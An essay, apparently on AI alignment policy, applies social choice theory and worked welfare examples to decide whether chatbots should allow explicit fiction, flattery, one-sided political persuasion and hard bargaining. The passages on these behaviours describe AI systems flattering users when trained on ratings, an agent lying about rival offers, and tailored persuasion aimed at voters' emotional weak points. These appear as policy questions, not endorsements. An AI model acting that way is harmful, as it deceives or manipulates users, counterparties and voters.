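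Personalization doesn't help when one decision affects several people, such as which of two patients gets a kidney. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They describe each person by the weights that person gives to features of the options, such as how long a patient has waited. They define a person's welfare as how much better the model's decisions are than coin flips, judged by that person's weights.

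If the requests in training resemble those the model later gets, ordinary training on anonymous comparisons provably has, on average, the same effect as answering each request by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. If raters always choose what they prefer, someone who barely cares has as much influence as someone who cares a lot.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to test how much this could matter. They compared letting randomly chosen people decide with choosing the option with the highest total welfare.

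| Decision | Welfare lost by letting random people decide |
|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Which of two groups to save in an accident | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. But in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people who had rated answers for Meta, maximizing total welfare would have left some raters worse off than coin flips. A developer can set a minimum level of welfare for everyone, but average welfare drops as that minimum rises. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

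These figures depend on simplified assumptions about what people value, and they count only the raters' welfare. A novelist who has lost income to machine-written fiction would not appear in the chatbot data unless she had rated answers. A developer that used this method to set limits on harm to others would itself have to add affected people who weren't raters.

### A thousand users and one setting

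Suppose a developer asks 1,000 adult users about a setting that allows explicit fiction. If 700 want it for themselves and 600 want the chatbot to refuse everyone, at least 300 must have given both answers, since the two groups add up to 1,300. The developer would allow the setting if it counted first-person preferences, but not if it counted societal judgments.

Now suppose each of the 700 gains 2 units of well-being from the setting, but 5 percent of them also each lose 20 units because they come to depend on it. People who don't use it lose 300 units in total. The table compares the true result with the result respondents would expect if they believed the setting harms 15 percent of its users.

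| | 5 percent harmed (true) | 15 percent harmed (believed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to 700 users | +1,400 | +1,400 |
| Losses to harmed users | −700 | −2,100 |
| Losses to outsiders | −300 | −300 |
| Total | +400 | −1,000 |

Respondents who believe the higher figure have good reason to want a refusal. They may care about the same things as the developer and weigh them the same way. The answer changes at 55 harmed users, or about 8 percent, so a mistaken belief about other people is enough to decide the policy. If 101 of the 600 changed their minds after learning the true figure, the majority for refusal would disappear.

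We can use the same numbers to explain why 300 people would give both answers. At a 15 percent risk, the setting is worth 2 − 0.15 × 20 = −1 to an average user. Someone who is sure she is not at risk expects to gain 2, so she will want the setting for herself and a refusal for everybody else. She could be wrong about the others, herself or both.

A positive total doesn't settle the matter, however. The 35 harmed users each end up 18 worse off so that others can have a modest pleasure. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a rule under which people accept a personal loss only if the benefit to everyone is large enough:

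(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain

Here γ again stands for public spirit. The net gain averages 0.4 per user over the 1,000 users, so a harmed user would accept the setting only if 18(1 − γ) ≤ 0.4γ. That requires γ to be at least 0.98, which means she would have to care almost entirely about the average. Very few people are like that, so a developer that allows the setting owes the 35 harmed users more than an assurance that the total is positive.

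A cautious default might protect them. Suppose the setting starts off and 420 of the 700 turn it on, and that the losses to outsiders shrink in proportion, to 180. The total then depends on how many of the 35 are among the 420:

- If 21 are, the same share as before, the total is 840 − 420 − 180 = 240.
- If the default deters people at risk and only 10 are, it is 840 − 200 − 180 = 460.
- If people at risk are the keenest and all 35 are, it is 840 − 700 − 180 = −40.

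A default that users can change may be better than open access or worse than a refusal. It works well if the users it discourages are the ones who would have been hurt.

*Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) reports a similar conflict between two counts in a nationally representative survey of 984 American adults about social media. About 66 percent agreed that platforms should remove sexually explicit posts for everyone. But when asked to choose between that and a setting that let each user decide, 55 percent chose the setting. So at least a fifth of respondents supported removal for everyone but preferred personal control when it was an option.

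Respondents who thought explicit posts had more influence on others were less likely to choose the setting. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that the public supports moderation partly because it overestimates this influence. They didn't measure the actual influence, so their survey can't establish that people overestimate it. Their recommendation to measure it is better supported.

### Four rules

A developer could use the two kinds of judgment in at least four ways. It could give everyone what most people want for themselves, or what most people want for everyone. It could set a cautious default that users can change. Or it could use societal judgments to set limits on harm to third parties and let each user decide everything else.

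In the example, following first-person majorities gives a total of 400, following societal majorities gives 0, and a cautious default gives somewhere between −40 and 460. The result of dividing the work depends on where the outsiders' losses come from. Suppose stories about real people, such as a user's coworkers, cause 250 of the 300 in losses. If a fixed limit on such stories prevents that harm and reduces users' enjoyment by 100, the total rises to 550. The limit raises the total this much because it separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. If novelists' lost income caused most of the 300, no limit on particular stories would help much.

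The rules give different results for the four behaviors in the table.

| Behavior | First-person majority | Societal majority | Cautious default | Limits on harm to others, users decide the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fiction | Allowed if most people want it for themselves | Refused if most people disapprove | Off until an adult turns it on | Allowed, but not about real people |
| Flattery | Common if the developer goes by ratings | Probably candor for everyone | Candor unless a user asks for praise | Each user's choice, unless the praise endangers someone |
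| One-sided political persuasion | Available to every campaign | Possibly refused, even for a school debate | Both sides, unless a user asks for one | Allowed, with limits on tailoring it to individuals at scale |
| Help in bargaining | The agent gets whatever it can | Possibly too soft on everyone | Honest, unless a user permits bluffing | No lying, but otherwise as tough as the user likes |

For adult fiction, both majority rules treat minorities badly. If 400 of the 1,000 users wanted explicit stories, following first-person majorities would deny the stories to all 400, even though the other 600 have no use for the feature. A cautious default that adults can change avoids this. In interviews for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), one participant appreciated that Instagram flagged sensitive images without stopping people from seeing them. A default for fiction could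 work similarly if adults can find the setting and someone checks who turns it on.

With flattery, it is hard to decide whether to follow people's ratings or their considered wish for truthfulness. A candid default that users can change respects that wish and still allows encouragement on request. Flattery mostly affects the user, so there is little need for a fixed limit. But if a man who has been drinking wants to hear that he is fine to drive, telling him so could endanger other people on the road.

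A changeable default protects people much less from political persuasion, because those most likely to change it are campaigns that want one-sided material to use on voters who never chose the setting. Gârbacea warns that a system with information about someone's values and emotional weak points could pick the arguments most likely to overcome their resistance. That is a reason to set a fixed limit on tailored messages at scale, but not to stop a student from getting a one-sided speech for a debate.

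Forcing neutrality on everyone also has a drawback. Gârbacea cites research finding that heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 percent. Most people in a society may also dislike one side's arguments more than the other's. Any limit should therefore cover how campaigns use the chatbot and apply equally to every party.

Bargaining is the clearest case against relying on defaults, because it can become a social dilemma. If users could set their AI to lie about rival offers, each would gain by doing so, but everyone would then have to spend time checking for lies. A user therefore has good reason to support a fixed limit on such lies, even though it also binds her. Hard bargaining without deception is different, since most people who haggle over a used car expect it from the other side.

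Dividing decisions between the societal majority and users handles all four behaviors at least as well as the other rules, and it allows cautious defaults for the decisions left to users. But it depends on a narrow definition of harm. If disapproval of what other people read counts as harm to a third party, the majority will decide everything again, which Dworkin wanted to prevent by excluding external preferences. The developer also needs to know which requests actually hurt somebody.

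### What to measure and what to ask

Several of the numbers in the example are facts that no survey of opinion can supply:

- how many users the behavior harms, how badly and for how long
- whether the users at risk are more or less likely to turn the setting on
- how much it costs people who don't use it, and which requests cause the cost
- what users do after a refusal, including whether they move to a product with fewer safeguards

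A developer could offer the setting to a random half of a group of adult volunteers and compare the two halves after several months on sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. It would need to watch for serious harm and stop the trial if any appeared. Harm to outsiders is harder to measure because they haven't volunteered for the trial. Researchers could study bargaining by comparing the prices that people get with and without a strong agent on the other side. They could study persuasion by surveying voters before and after they receive tailored messages.

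Users have to answer other questions themselves, such as how much they value a story or an encouraging reply, and a developer still has to ask carefully. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when training picks up how strongly raters feel, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating. Asking people to give something up for the setting, such as another feature they like, helps keep them honest.

Measurement also can't settle whether 35 people's large losses matter more than 665 people's small gains, and it can only partly settle what counts as harm, as the Reddit figures show. A user who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night might call it a dependency or the best part of his day. Societal judgments are well suited to choosing such definitions and trade-offs, especially if people make those judgments before anyone knows which policy the results will support.

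### Who decides that people are mistaken?

If the developer announces that 5 percent of users are harmed and that the 600 who wanted a refusal had been misinformed, those 600 have reason to be suspicious. The developer profits from the setting, holds the data, and now has a reason to ignore them. A developer worried about bad publicity could likewise dismiss the 700 by announcing that they don't understand their own interests.

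One reply is that developers already make decisions of this kind. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a company training on anonymous ratings gives some people more influence than others just by choosing whom to recruit as raters. It also spreads the resulting harm unevenly, whether or not it has considered how that harm is distributed. This is true, but it only shows that the present arrangement has the same fault.

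A better reply is that the developer can avoid overruling anybody by publishing the evidence and asking the same people again. If 101 or more of the 600 change their minds, there is no longer a majority for refusal. If all 600 still want a refusal, the developer can no longer attribute their view to a factual error, and would have to say openly that it is leaving the choice to individual users despite the majority's objection.

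New information may not change people's views much. Lee and colleagues gave some participants the true figures on toxic accounts. Compared with a control group, those participants felt more positive and saw slightly less moral decline in the country, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. The researchers did not ask them about restrictions, so it is unclear whether the correction would have changed what they wanted platforms to do.

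Flanigan and colleagues address a similar objection to their own model, that a vote would be unnecessary if the designer of an election could find out which option does the most good. They answer that people could see an imposed choice as undemocratic, and that voters should decide how much weight the common good deserves. They recommend deliberation, in which participants hear from those affected before they vote. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies in this way on same-sex marriage and abortion. A developer could convene one to set limits on political persuasion, drawing members at random and including people who don't use chatbots.

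The public may not want governments to take over this task. Clear majorities across countries prefer that social and video platforms set their own content policies, according to the Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, though people see generative AI companies a little differently. But people who want a company to write its own rules might still not want it to be the only judge of the evidence behind them.

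The developer could reduce that conflict of interest by committing in advance. In the example, it would publish its definition of harm and the 8 percent threshold before the trial began, let outside researchers collect and analyze the data, and promise to withdraw the setting if the result exceeded the threshold. It would still choose which behaviors to study, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should hold that kind of power. Outsiders could at least count how often the company concludes that the public is mistaken when correcting the mistake would cost the company money.
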